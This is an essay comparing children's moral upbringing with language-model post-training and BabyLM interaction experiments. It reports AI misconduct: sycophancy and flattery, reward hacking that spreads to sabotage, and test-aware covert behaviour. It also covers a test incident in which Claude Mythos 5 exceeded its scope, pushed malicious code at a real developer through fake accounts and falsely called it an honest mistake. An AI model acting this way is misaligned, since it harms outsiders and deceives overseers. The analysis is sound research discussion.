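Changed behaviour is still not enough to show that a system is committed to a norm. A chatbot that stopped doing anything that drew a complaint would pass the sanction test, but it would also apologise for correct answers. A better experiment would mix justified complaints with unjustified ones. If a model has told a user that phone calls during films are rude, it should reconsider when he explains that the screening is a sing-along where everyone is filming, but not when he only gets angry. The experiment could also include a breach by someone else, to test whether the model objects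 without being asked, and whether it still objects when doing so makes its own task harder.

A system that showed these dispositions reliably, in new situations and over long periods, would be strong evidence that dispositions are enough for being bound by a norm. If serious attempts to build them into systems without feelings kept failing, that would be evidence that feeling is necessary. No experiment could persuade someone who makes feeling part of the definition of being bound. But if models have to meet the same standard as children for holding a norm, the test is whether they have the dispositions. Experiments so far show that models respond to social pressure, but not that they can tell deserved criticism from undeserved.

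### From holding a norm to moral status

Zawidzki and his co-authors think that normative attitudes would give a machine a claim to be treated somewhat like a person. *Artificial Persons*, a paper by Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar discussed in the blog post *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons*, uses a different standard. They set aside the usual question of whether AI systems can feel anything and start from the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a full member of society needs a sense of justice and a conception of what is good in life. They argue that neither capacity requires feeling, so an AI system with both would be a person with the same moral status as a human being. They don't believe that current systems have these capacities or that future ones will develop them spontaneously, but they think it may soon be possible to design systems that have them.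 A sense of justice demands far more than accepting correction about phones in cinemas, so a machine could hold many norms and still not be a person by this standard.

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) lists agency, theory of mind and self-awareness as necessary conditions for being a person, and finds the evidence on current systems inconclusive for all three. Ward argues that if AI systems are persons, trying to control them and align them with human aims may be ethically untenable.

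In *Mindshaping and AI*, Dorsch (2025) considers a social robot that learns its community's changing norms and comes to regulate itself by them. He urges caution about developing such a robot, because trying to cultivate moral responsibility in machines might destabilise people's moral practices.

In their paper on personhood, Leibo and colleagues reject the search for a threshold. They describe being a person as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers, and argue that the community can confer each part separately. Maritime law allows a court to arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has caused, because its owners are often far away and hard to sue. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. In 2017 New Zealand gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which the local Māori regard as an ancestor. A court could similarly sanction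 an AI agent that pays for its own servers and has outlived its owner by seizing its funds, without giving it a vote.

Being open to sanctions in this legal sense is different from being bound by a norm. Arresting a ship doesn't change the ship, although it may lead the owner to make the crew sail more carefully. An agent without an owner has nobody to make such a correction, so seizing its funds would compensate the victims but would prevent further harm only if the seizure stopped the agent or changed its later behaviour.

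## Is post-training like an upbringing?

Post-training is the natural counterpart of an upbringing because it is the stage at which developers deliberately try to give a model good manners. Suppose a woman knits a scarf and asks her four-year-old niece what she thinks of it. "It's ugly," says the girl. Now suppose a chatbot still in training is given a photograph of the scarf and the same question, and it gives the same reply. The girl's father and the chatbot's developer both want a better answer next time, but they go about it differently.

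### One rude reply, two corrections

The girl sees her aunt's face fall before anyone speaks to her. Her father then takes her aside and explains that her aunt spent weeks on the scarf and is hurt. "But she asked me!" says the girl. Her father admits that she has a point. He tells her she should mention a hole in the scarf if her aunt asks about holes, but she needn't announce that she dislikes it.

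The chatbot's blunt reply about the scarf goes to a rater, who didn't knit it and so isn't hurt. The rater compares the reply with a gentler one, such as "The colours are lovely, though one end looks a bit loose", and prefers the gentler one. A reward model trained on many such choices gives blunt replies low scores, and the training program then makes the chatbot less likely to produce them.

The girl has heard from the person she hurt and from someone who looks after her. The chatbot is corrected by a stranger, or by a program that imitates strangers' choices. The girl can learn about her aunt from her aunt's face, but the chatbot is trained on evidence of what raters like. Raters may like replies that wouldn't help the woman with the scarf, who perhaps wanted to know whether she could sell it.

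The father also gave a reason. The psychologist Martin Hoffman called this kind of discipline "induction" because it draws the child's attention to how her act affected someone else. A score comes without a reason, so if "It's ugly" scores badly, the score alone doesn't show whether the reply was too short, too negative or unkind. Many comparisons narrow the possibilities, much as many examples do for a child. But parents, too, often just say "no" or "don't" and leave the child to work out the reason.

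When the girl objected, her father refined the rule. A model in training can object too, but its objection is part of the reply that the reward model scores. If raters dislike being argued with, training makes objections rarer, including sound ones.

A child has a lasting relationship with her parents, and it seems to affect what she learns. In 1995 the psychologists Grazyna Kochanska and Nazan Aksan distinguished toddlers who complied with their mothers wholeheartedly from those who complied only while their mothers kept reminding them. The wholehearted ones were more likely to leave forbidden toys alone when nobody was watching, and they and their mothers tended to be cheerful together. This is a correlation, and a child's easy-going temperament may explain both the compliance and the cheerfulness. But nothing in post-training corresponds to the relationship. A rater may never work with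 the model again, and the model has no history with any particular rater.

The girl will go on learning after this conversation and will soon be correcting a younger cousin, but developers usually stop changing a model's parameters when they release it. If a user tells the chatbot that it was rude, it can be more polite for the rest of that conversation, because the complaint is part of the text it is continuing. Unless the chatbot has a memory feature, its next conversation starts without the complaint. Developers may use such complaints to train a later version.

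The word "reward" can mislead here because it means different things in parenting and post-training. Parents sometimes reward children, and this can backfire. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2008 that 20-month-olds who had received toys for helping an adult later helped less than those who had received praise or nothing. The toys gave the children something else to want. In post-training, a reward is a number that a program uses to change the model's parameters. The model need not want the reward or have information about it, so the finding about toddlers doesn't directly apply. Training with rewards goes wrong in other ways, mostly because developers reward something slightly different from what they intended.

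### Rules in writing, with reasons

Some of the first researchers to train norms into language models used material written for children. In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) worked with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that would continue a story with murder or rudeness as readily as with kindness. For plots from popular fiction, they adapted an earlier classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. That classifier worked poorly on everyday stories, so they trained another for those, using judgements they had collected themselves. Training added a penalty to the loss whenever the classifier labelled one of GPT-2's sentences as breaking a norm. According to human judges, the share of such sentences fell from 58 to 23 per cent for everyday stories,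 but only from 73 to 53 per cent for plots from popular fiction. GPT-2 learned to describe bad behaviour less often, which falls short of learning to follow norms itself.

A year later, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison of OpenAI wrote down the positions they wanted GPT-3 to take on sensitive topics before training it. They paid a writer to answer 80 questions, such as what makes a person beautiful, in keeping with those positions. Training GPT-3 on the answers noticeably changed its replies to other questions on the same topics, and the effect was greatest in the largest models. A control set of passages from books and Wikipedia had less effect. The answers probably made GPT-3 use what it had already learned about tact in pre-training, since 80 examples could hardly have taught it that, and larger models had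 probably learned more.

Today's developers write much longer documents and explain their reasoning. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company says it generally prefers to cultivate judgement and explain its reasons rather than lay down rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. One reason is that Anthropic worries about what a model might conclude from a rigid rule. A model trained always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when that doesn't help the person, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping.

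The constitution also covers a case much like the scarf. Anthropic notes that many people think it acceptable to say they love a present they dislike, but asks Claude not to tell even white lies of this kind. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and put it kindly. Anthropic argues that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them, and that because a model talks to so many people, repeated small lies could damage that trust. The girl will probably learn within a few years that such lies are acceptable. Anthropic departs from an ordinary upbringing here because it thinks a chatbot's position in society calls for a different norm.

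Anthropic uses the document to generate training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible replies. A model therefore learns from the text of the reasons, and not only from scores given by someone who has read them. OpenAI's researchers described a related method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. They had a model reason about written safety rules before answering, removed the rules from the prompt, and trained the model on the resulting reasoning and answers. The model learned to recall the relevant rule without being shown it. In a second stage, another model that could see the rules scored its answers.

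OpenAI and Apollo Research applied this method to covert behaviour, such as secretly withholding information relevant to a task. They reported in 2025 that the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness accounted for some of the improvement. The experiment also does not show that the reasons caused the improvement, since the models received rules, examples and rewards as well.

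Anthropic invites Claude to disagree with the constitution and says it has asked Claude models for feedback on it, which goes some way towards giving the learner a say. But in the conversation about the scarf, the girl's father had to answer her on the spot, whereas Anthropic decides whether to answer Claude at all. Anthropic has also trained the model whose opinion it is asking for.

### Learning to please

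Ratings can work against the norm about white lies. Suppose raters compare a flattering reply about the scarf with an honest one, and 60 per cent of them pick the flattery. By the formula that links reward scores to raters' choices, the flattering reply scores ln(0.6/0.4) higher. If the model at first writes either reply equally often, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, the ideal result of training is:

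odds of flattery = (0.6/0.4)^(1/0.1) = 1.5^10 ≈ 58 to 1

The model now flatters 98 per cent of the time, although only 60 per cent of raters preferred flattery. A heavier penalty would make it flatter less often. With a penalty weight of 1, it would flatter 60 per cent of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred it.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user challenged the answers of one of them, Claude 1.3, it wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. They also found that, in the human choices developers use for training, agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply a person would prefer.

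These assistants are long out of date, but the problem has persisted. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too fawning. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept sycophancy in check. In this case users' feedback made the model's behavior worse, even though users are closer than paid raters to the people a chatbot might hurt.

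*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, including in cases of deceit and manipulation. In experiments where people discussed a quarrel, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its replies as better. An aunt will eventually stop asking her niece's opinion if the niece praises everything, but a rating given straight after a reply can't reflect a reaction that comes later.

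The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that the phrasing of a user's input also affects how sycophantic a model is. The finding comes from its paper *Ask Don't Tell*, as summarized on AISI's blog.

Children want to please too, and they sometimes praise presents they dislike. But a child has to please several people who want different things. If she tells her aunt that a scarf her aunt gave her is lovely and tells her father that it's ugly, one of them may find out. A chatbot can agree with both sides of a quarrel in separate conversations without either side knowing.

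Post-training can also make models less like the people whose writing they learned from, for example in the opinions they express. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from American opinion polls to several models, including some trained on human feedback. One of these, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, often put nearly all its probability on a single answer. For example, it put more than 99 per cent on approval of President Biden, about whom Americans were divided. Its views also resembled those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans more than earlier models' views did.

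Certainty alone doesn't make a model unlike a person, since a single girl also has only one opinion about Biden, if she has any. But girls brought up in different homes will disagree with each other, while all the users of a chatbot talk to the same model. Post-training may therefore remove some of the variation that pre-training had captured, which matters to anyone using a model to predict what a population finds appropriate. These models are old, though, and GPT-4.5 accurately estimated average American ratings, so a model can still describe other people's views well after post-training, at least when someone asks for them.

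### How far a lesson spreads

If 80 good examples can change a model's replies on a range of topics, bad examples may do so too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw the reply didn't mention. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or people. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, about 20 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

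In a control experiment, the replies contained the same flawed code, but the user now said that he needed it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples learned to write the same flaws but showed almost no sign of the wider change. The wider change therefore depended on what the flawed code implied about its writer, who was deceiving a user in the original examples and helping a teacher in the control.

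*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives more direct evidence for this explanation. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on text by or about morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made a model's answers worse, and suppressing it made them better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the damage.

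This is roughly what the theory of people as pattern completers predicts. If a model continues the text as "a person such as I" would, then training that changes what sort of person that is should change the model's behaviour everywhere. Children may also draw conclusions about themselves from what they do, but we wouldn't expect a girl who learned to cheat at cards to start advocating slavery. One possible reason is that she has years of memories of being kind to her aunt and her friends, which a few games of cards don't outweigh. Another is that she cares about those people. We can't tell from the experiments with models which explanation is right.

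Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately, but bad examples can also arise by accident, when a model finds a way to get a reward without doing the task. Developers call this reward hacking. For example, if a programming task counts as solved when a set of tests reports success, a model can get the reward by making the tests report success without writing a working program.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pre-trained model documents describing reward hacks, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to them. When the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also worsened on every measure of misconduct they tested, though they had never trained it to misbehave in those ways. When they asked it to help with the code for a project on detecting reward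 hacking, for instance, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

The researchers then tried ordinary post-training with human feedback, using chat-like prompts. The good behavior this produced did not spread as widely as the bad behavior had. The model behaved well in conversations like the ones it had trained on but continued to misbehave in some longer tasks where it acted on its own.

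The researchers had much more success when they added a line to the prompt during training telling the model that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Apparently, because the cheating was permitted, the model did not generalise from it to other kinds of wrongdoing.

Children draw a similar distinction, as when they objected less to the puppet Max tipping the board if he wasn't playing the game. A girl can bluff her father at cards and still think it wrong to lie to him about who broke a vase. Children and models are more alike here than one might expect, because what they learn from an act depends on what the act counts as. But few parents would risk letting a daughter cheat at every game and relying on a remark beforehand to keep her honest. Anthropic's researchers treated the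 line as a safeguard for when they fail to prevent the cheating itself.

### Can fine-tuning produce forethought?

In *Getting It Right* (2024), the philosopher Jacob Browning argues that models that work by predicting the next word will inevitably produce inappropriate output. He says that saying the right thing takes planning and forethought, which fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) can't add to next-word prediction. He expects that developers' efforts will make replies ever blander without making them accurate or appropriate.

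The girl's second attempt shows what he means. To be both honest and kind about the scarf, she has to know how her sentence will end before she starts it. If she starts with "I don't like", it's already too late to be kind. A model that picks one word at a time would seem to be always at risk of starting a sentence it can't finish politely.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives some support to the first half of this argument. It describes a fine-tuned model as still a model of how words are distributed in human language, with the distribution slightly skewed towards what users and raters would approve of. But it adds that what a system can do depends more on the finished product than on the process that made it. CSET similarly considers "predicting the next word" an incomplete description of most models in use, because of what developers do after pre-training.

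A model can also plan while producing one word at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. It then wrote a line that led up to that word. When Anthropic researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It makes sense that a model trained to predict text would learn to plan, because the people who wrote the text planned their sentences, and a model that represents the plan will predict the words better.

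Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so one could draft "It's ugly", reason about how the aunt would react, and reply with something else. Planning a rhyme is much easier than planning a tactful reply, so neither fact shows that models plan socially as well as people do. But together they undermine the claim that next-word prediction rules out planning.

Browning's other predictions have fared better. Chatbots that advised users of a relationship forum were milder than human commenters, even in cases of abuse, which fits his prediction that they would be bland. Models are also still unreliable. Even the best ones in *Humanity's First Exam* were less dependable over repeated tries than on a single one. But the strongest recent evidence that post-training falls short comes from a model that planned ahead for a long time and used its plans to do something wrong.

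### A model that knew better

In July 2026, AISI tested how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models, had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off some of the usual safeguards. In the most serious run, the model failed to reach the data by the permitted route and decided, without good evidence, that it could get in through a software project on the public internet. The project belonged to a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to the project's code and used fake accounts to press the developer to accept it.

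According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an outside developer warned that the change was malicious. Mythos 5 called the change an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to add the malicious code again. Nobody accepted the change, and AISI (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the test's intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct towards the developer "a severe form of dishonesty". In an assessment of four earlier incidents, Anthropic had already described two recurring faults in its models. They tended to dismiss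 or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

AISI accepted some responsibility. The Record reports that AISI's design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, and that some tasks had no permitted solution because of setup mistakes. AISI also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had been unclear until then whether models with alignment training needed to be told. In other words, the testers had assumed the models would follow this norm without being instructed to.

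*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model had simply misunderstood the situation. During long tasks, models periodically summarise their work so far and continue from the summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue with a simulated internet, or asked it whether an attack would harm anyone and whether it was allowed.

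After about four additions of facts that justified not attacking, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked anyway, and it did so in every run they observed even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and conduct in just three models, all Anthropic's.

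The models' written reasoning suggests how the gap arises. Only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, included explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often concluded that the developer was simulated. For example, it inferred from an instruction file for AI coding tools that the project's owner must be an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the developer wasn't real. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task, though they couldn't examine the training that might have caused it.

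To see whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the usual explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Usual reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or out of bounds |
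| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but seemingly for different reasons. A model that does not attack because the attack is too difficult may do so once it becomes more capable. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated that the results it was given were fabricated.

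Human learners also say one thing and do another. Young children who endorse equal sharing still keep more of the stickers for themselves, but they know that they will, and they don't need to believe that the other child is imaginary. Adults are better at that sort of excuse, so Mythos 5's reasoning has a human counterpart too. The model's reaction to criticism is more telling. When an outsider objected, it changed what it said but not what it did. Anagnou and Salge proposed this pattern as a sign that a sanction affects nothing the agent has at stake. People who are caught also make insincere apologies, but most of them have to go on living among those who caught them.

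The children in the sticker experiments were also at a stage that older children had outgrown. Anthropic's newer models likewise attack much less often than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't be confident of that, because the newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of its runs. The newer models may have learned the norm more thoroughly, or they may behave better because they suspect a test, like the teenager who keeps quiet in the cinema while the usher stands in the aisle. A parent can watch how a child behaves over the following years, but evaluators have to judge a new model within weeks or months, from scenarios that it may recognise as tests.

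## Would a model learn norms as children do if it learned through interaction?

Children pick up norms while they are still learning to talk, from people who react to what they do. A language model is trained on text first and gets feedback later, from raters or a reward model. Developers could instead have a model interact with others from early in training. If children and models differ mainly in how they are taught, such a model should learn norms more as a child does.

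The idea is older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) suggested building a machine that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, rather than programming an adult mind directly. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so would be easy to imitate in a program. He assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

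Turing thought a machine could learn from a teacher, provided that the two could communicate in both directions. He did not expect it to be taught exactly as a child is, because it would have no legs and so could not be sent to fill the coal scuttle, and he thought other children would make fun of it at school.

Turing planned to use rewards and punishments, but noted that if a pupil learns from nothing else, the amount of information it receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the words of a poem this way would take a blow for every wrong guess. So the machine would also need a language for receiving instructions. Turing tried teaching a simple child machine, but said his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

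### Words heard and words read

Developers today do most of a model's training before it learns through interaction. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, estimate that a large model such as Meta's Llama trains on about ten trillion words, while most children hear no more than 100 million by age 12. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, give the same figure for models but estimate that a child has met between 100 million and a billion words by age 13. Both estimates for children draw on the same study of all-day recordings, yet their upper limits differ tenfold, so they are rough.

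On these figures, a model is trained on 10,000 to 100,000 times as many words as a child hears. At the lower estimate for children, a child would need 1.2 million years to hear that many words.

The three-year-olds who correct a puppet have heard far less language than a twelve-year-old. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, estimate that children aged two to three have heard 10 to 20 million words. A three-year-old has learned whatever she knows about norms from roughly that much language, along with everything she has seen and done.

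In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. The organisers supply a collection of text, though entrants may use their own. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29 million of the collection's 100 million words come from recorded conversations with children. Most of the rest come from children's stories, film subtitles and a simplified encyclopedia.

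The main test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and checks whether the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model reviewed scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and individual adults score close to 90. A child-sized amount of text is therefore enough for a model to learn a good deal of grammar. But on some of the constructions that interest linguists most, such as forming questions, models of this kind hardly do better than guessing.

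These models do worse on social tests. Charpentier and colleagues describe a study of whether they notice when a speaker breaks the norms of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. Another BabyLM test, EWoK, measures basic knowledge of the physical and social world by having models choose the more plausible of two statements. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025), a model trained only on conversations with children scored 50.2 per cent on EWoK and one trained on the organisers' mixed collection scored 51.9, both close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

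None of this measures whether a model has learned a norm such as not hitting. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official tests for 2026, which cover grammar, world knowledge, the meaning of texts, people's reading times and the age at which children learn words. None is devoted to social norms.

The training text may also teach bad norms. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier BabyLM collection contained racist and sexualised sentences, and was more hateful than the text used for some larger models. Models trained on it could produce hate speech, which made it hard for them to hold a conversation with a teacher model. The organisers have released a cleaned version. A child may also overhear hateful remarks, but she sees how the people around her react to them.

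### Rewarding a learner for being understood

Children learn from being understood, as when a toddler says "up" and gets lifted. Stöpler and colleagues tried to give a language model this kind of experience with a game for two models. The speaker, which stood for the child, read a passage and summarised it. The listener, which was already fluent, then had to answer a question about the passage using only the summary. The closer its answer was to the right one, the more reward the speaker earned.

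A speaker could win this game by copying out the whole passage, so the researchers added a penalty for length in some runs:

score = (1 − λ) × match between answers − λ × (length of summary / length of passage)

λ sets how much brevity matters. If λ is 0.5, a summary 70 per cent as long as the passage with a match of 0.6 scores −0.05, while one 20 per cent as long with a match of 0.4 scores 0.10. The speaker therefore scores higher with the shorter summary, even though the listener understands less.

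With no penalty for length, the speakers' summaries grew from about half the passage to over 70 per cent of it. Under a heavy penalty, the speakers dropped words like "the" and "of", rather as toddlers do. But their grammar did not improve on either measure. These speakers had already been trained on a great deal of text. When the researchers started with an untrained model and mixed the game with ordinary next-word prediction, the model's reward did not rise in any of four runs, and its output soon became nonsense.

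Padovani and colleagues trained a small model on 10 million words of conversation from CHILDES, an archive of recorded talk between children and adults. They then trained it to prefer children's real replies, using thousands of caregivers' remarks, each paired with the child's actual reply and one picked at random from elsewhere. On new pairs, the model chose the real reply 68.4 per cent of the time, up from 64.3 per cent before this training. When a larger model wrote the children's replies instead, the rate rose only to 64.9 per cent. Scores on grammar tests did not improve in either case.

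A storytelling model by Mayer Martins and colleagues won BabyLM's interaction division in 2025. Their student model continued a story that began "Once upon a time", and a larger teacher model gave the continuation 0 to 3 points each for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward was the total plus a bonus for length. A student pretrained on 90 million words before this training scored higher than one pretrained on 500 million words and given no such training. The researchers conclude that a million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million extra words of pretraining.

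This somewhat overstates the saving, because the million words exclude the student's own writing, which was 331,200 stories of up to 100 tokens each. The same model gave the rewards and judged the improvement, so the student may partly have learned to write what that particular model scores highly. The student's grammar hardly changed. Its clearest gain outside storytelling was in tracking which objects were in which box, where accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. A student that had read only 20 million words got almost no points for its stories before or after the training.

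In the overall BabyLM ranking for 2025, which averages many tests, this winner scored 37.6, while the best models trained on text alone scored up to 43.5. But those text-only models also had a better design. A text-only model with the same design as the storyteller scored 36.2, so interaction may have helped a little. The organisers closed the interaction division in 2026, partly because it drew few entries and none had beaten the text-only ones, though entrants may still use interaction in the main divisions.

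These experiments suggest that interaction can refine a skill a model already has but does little for a model that is only starting to learn. Babies, by contrast, exchange smiles and sounds with their parents for months before they know a word, and nothing in these experiments corresponds to that stage.

An earlier project, the SocialAI School, tried to include some of it. Grgur Kovač and colleagues released it in 2023 as a set of simple simulated worlds based on the theories of the developmental psychologists Michael Tomasello and Jerome Bruner. In one kind of task, an agent had to find an apple by following another character's pointing. Agents trained by reinforcement learning managed this in situations like those they had practised in, but had trouble in new ones. Infants begin to follow pointing at around their first birthday and soon do so with almost anything.

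### What caregivers' reactions teach

Real caregivers react in several ways at once, and researchers could not ethically withhold one kind of reaction from a child for years to see what difference it makes, but they can do this with a model. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) first trained small models on what adults say to children in CHILDES. They then used the same recordings to train several reward models, each of which learned what kinds of children's remarks tend to draw a particular reaction. Finally, they used each reward model to train a small model to say things that would draw that reaction, or avoid it if the reaction was "huh?" or "what?".

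The table shows how much, in percentage points, each reward changed the probability that a sentence the model produced was grammatical. The models had first trained on one million or ten million words.

| What the reward model looked for | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver reuses the child's sentence pattern | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Caregiver does not have to ask what the child meant | +5.0 | +3.1 |
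| Caregiver says "okay" or "yeah" | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Caregiver responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Caregiver stays on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The strongest effect came from caregivers echoing the child's sentence, which few parents would think of as teaching. For example, a child says "I eat", and her mother says "Mommy eats too". Adults probably find it easier to reuse a well-formed sentence than a garbled one, so an echo is a sign that the child's sentence was correct. Staying on topic may have had the opposite effect because caregivers also do this when they rephrase a child's mistake.

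None of the rewards reliably improved the models' scores on tests like BLiMP. The models' sentences became more grammatical, but the models may not have learned any grammar that applies beyond the kinds of sentence they practised.

A warm response is the closest of these reactions to the approval that helps sustain social norms, and it made the models' grammar slightly worse. This is weak evidence about norms, because parents seldom use approval to teach grammar. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported that parents' approval depended on whether what a child said was true, not on whether it was grammatical. A parent may well say "That's right" to a toddler who says "Her curl my hair", but wouldn't respond that way if she hit her brother. Grammar is therefore one of the areas where we should expect approval and disapproval to matter least. Researchers could use the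 same method to study norms by training a reward model on what children did just before somebody told them off, though written transcripts leave out much of what children do.

### Fair comparisons

Researchers who want to train a model on conversation soon run out of recordings, so some have a larger model write the conversations. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared one such collection, written by GPT-4, with real transcripts. The vocabulary was similar, but fragments, such as "uh-huh" or an abandoned sentence, made up between 31 and 46 per cent of real utterances and fewer than 5 per cent of those GPT-4 wrote for children of five and over. More than half of GPT-4's utterances were complex sentences, compared with 9 to 27 per cent of the real ones.

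This could distort a study of norms more than a study of vocabulary. Real parents often just say "no" or "don't", so a model has a much easier task than a child if its simulated parents explain themselves in well-formed sentences. This problem may be fixable, since Bunzeck and Padovani found in a pilot study that further training on real dialogues made a small model's conversations more lifelike.

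Even a model trained on as many words as a child hears has a different experience of them. Bazin and colleagues point out that most of these models go through their text between three and ten times, whereas a child hears each remark once. Researchers also disagree about what mixture of text would be realistic. The proportion of speech addressed to children makes no consistent difference to the models' grammar, which Bazin and colleagues take as a sign that models and children learn in different ways. Children may notice things that a transcript doesn't record, such as whether the speaker is the person who looks after them.

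The choice of test also matters. Vázquez Martínez worked with Yang, who proposed the Tolerance Principle, to study how 12 two-year-olds and 45 models use "a" and "the". A child has to learn that both words can go with almost any noun, and which one suits the conversation. If a mother says "I'll make you a gate", her son may answer "Found a gate". If she asks "Have you ever had an itch?", he may answer "That's *the* itch over there". Adults talking to each other switch between the two words in 21.5 per cent of such exchanges, and the two-year-olds switched in 22.6 per cent.

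Thirty of the 45 models combined the words with nouns as freely as they should, including some trained on only 10 million words. But two of these 10-million-word models switched in about 43 per cent of exchanges, as though what the mother had just said had little effect on their choice. Only two models passed both tests, one trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion. One model that picked the same word as the child about 90 per cent of the time still narrowly failed the switching test.

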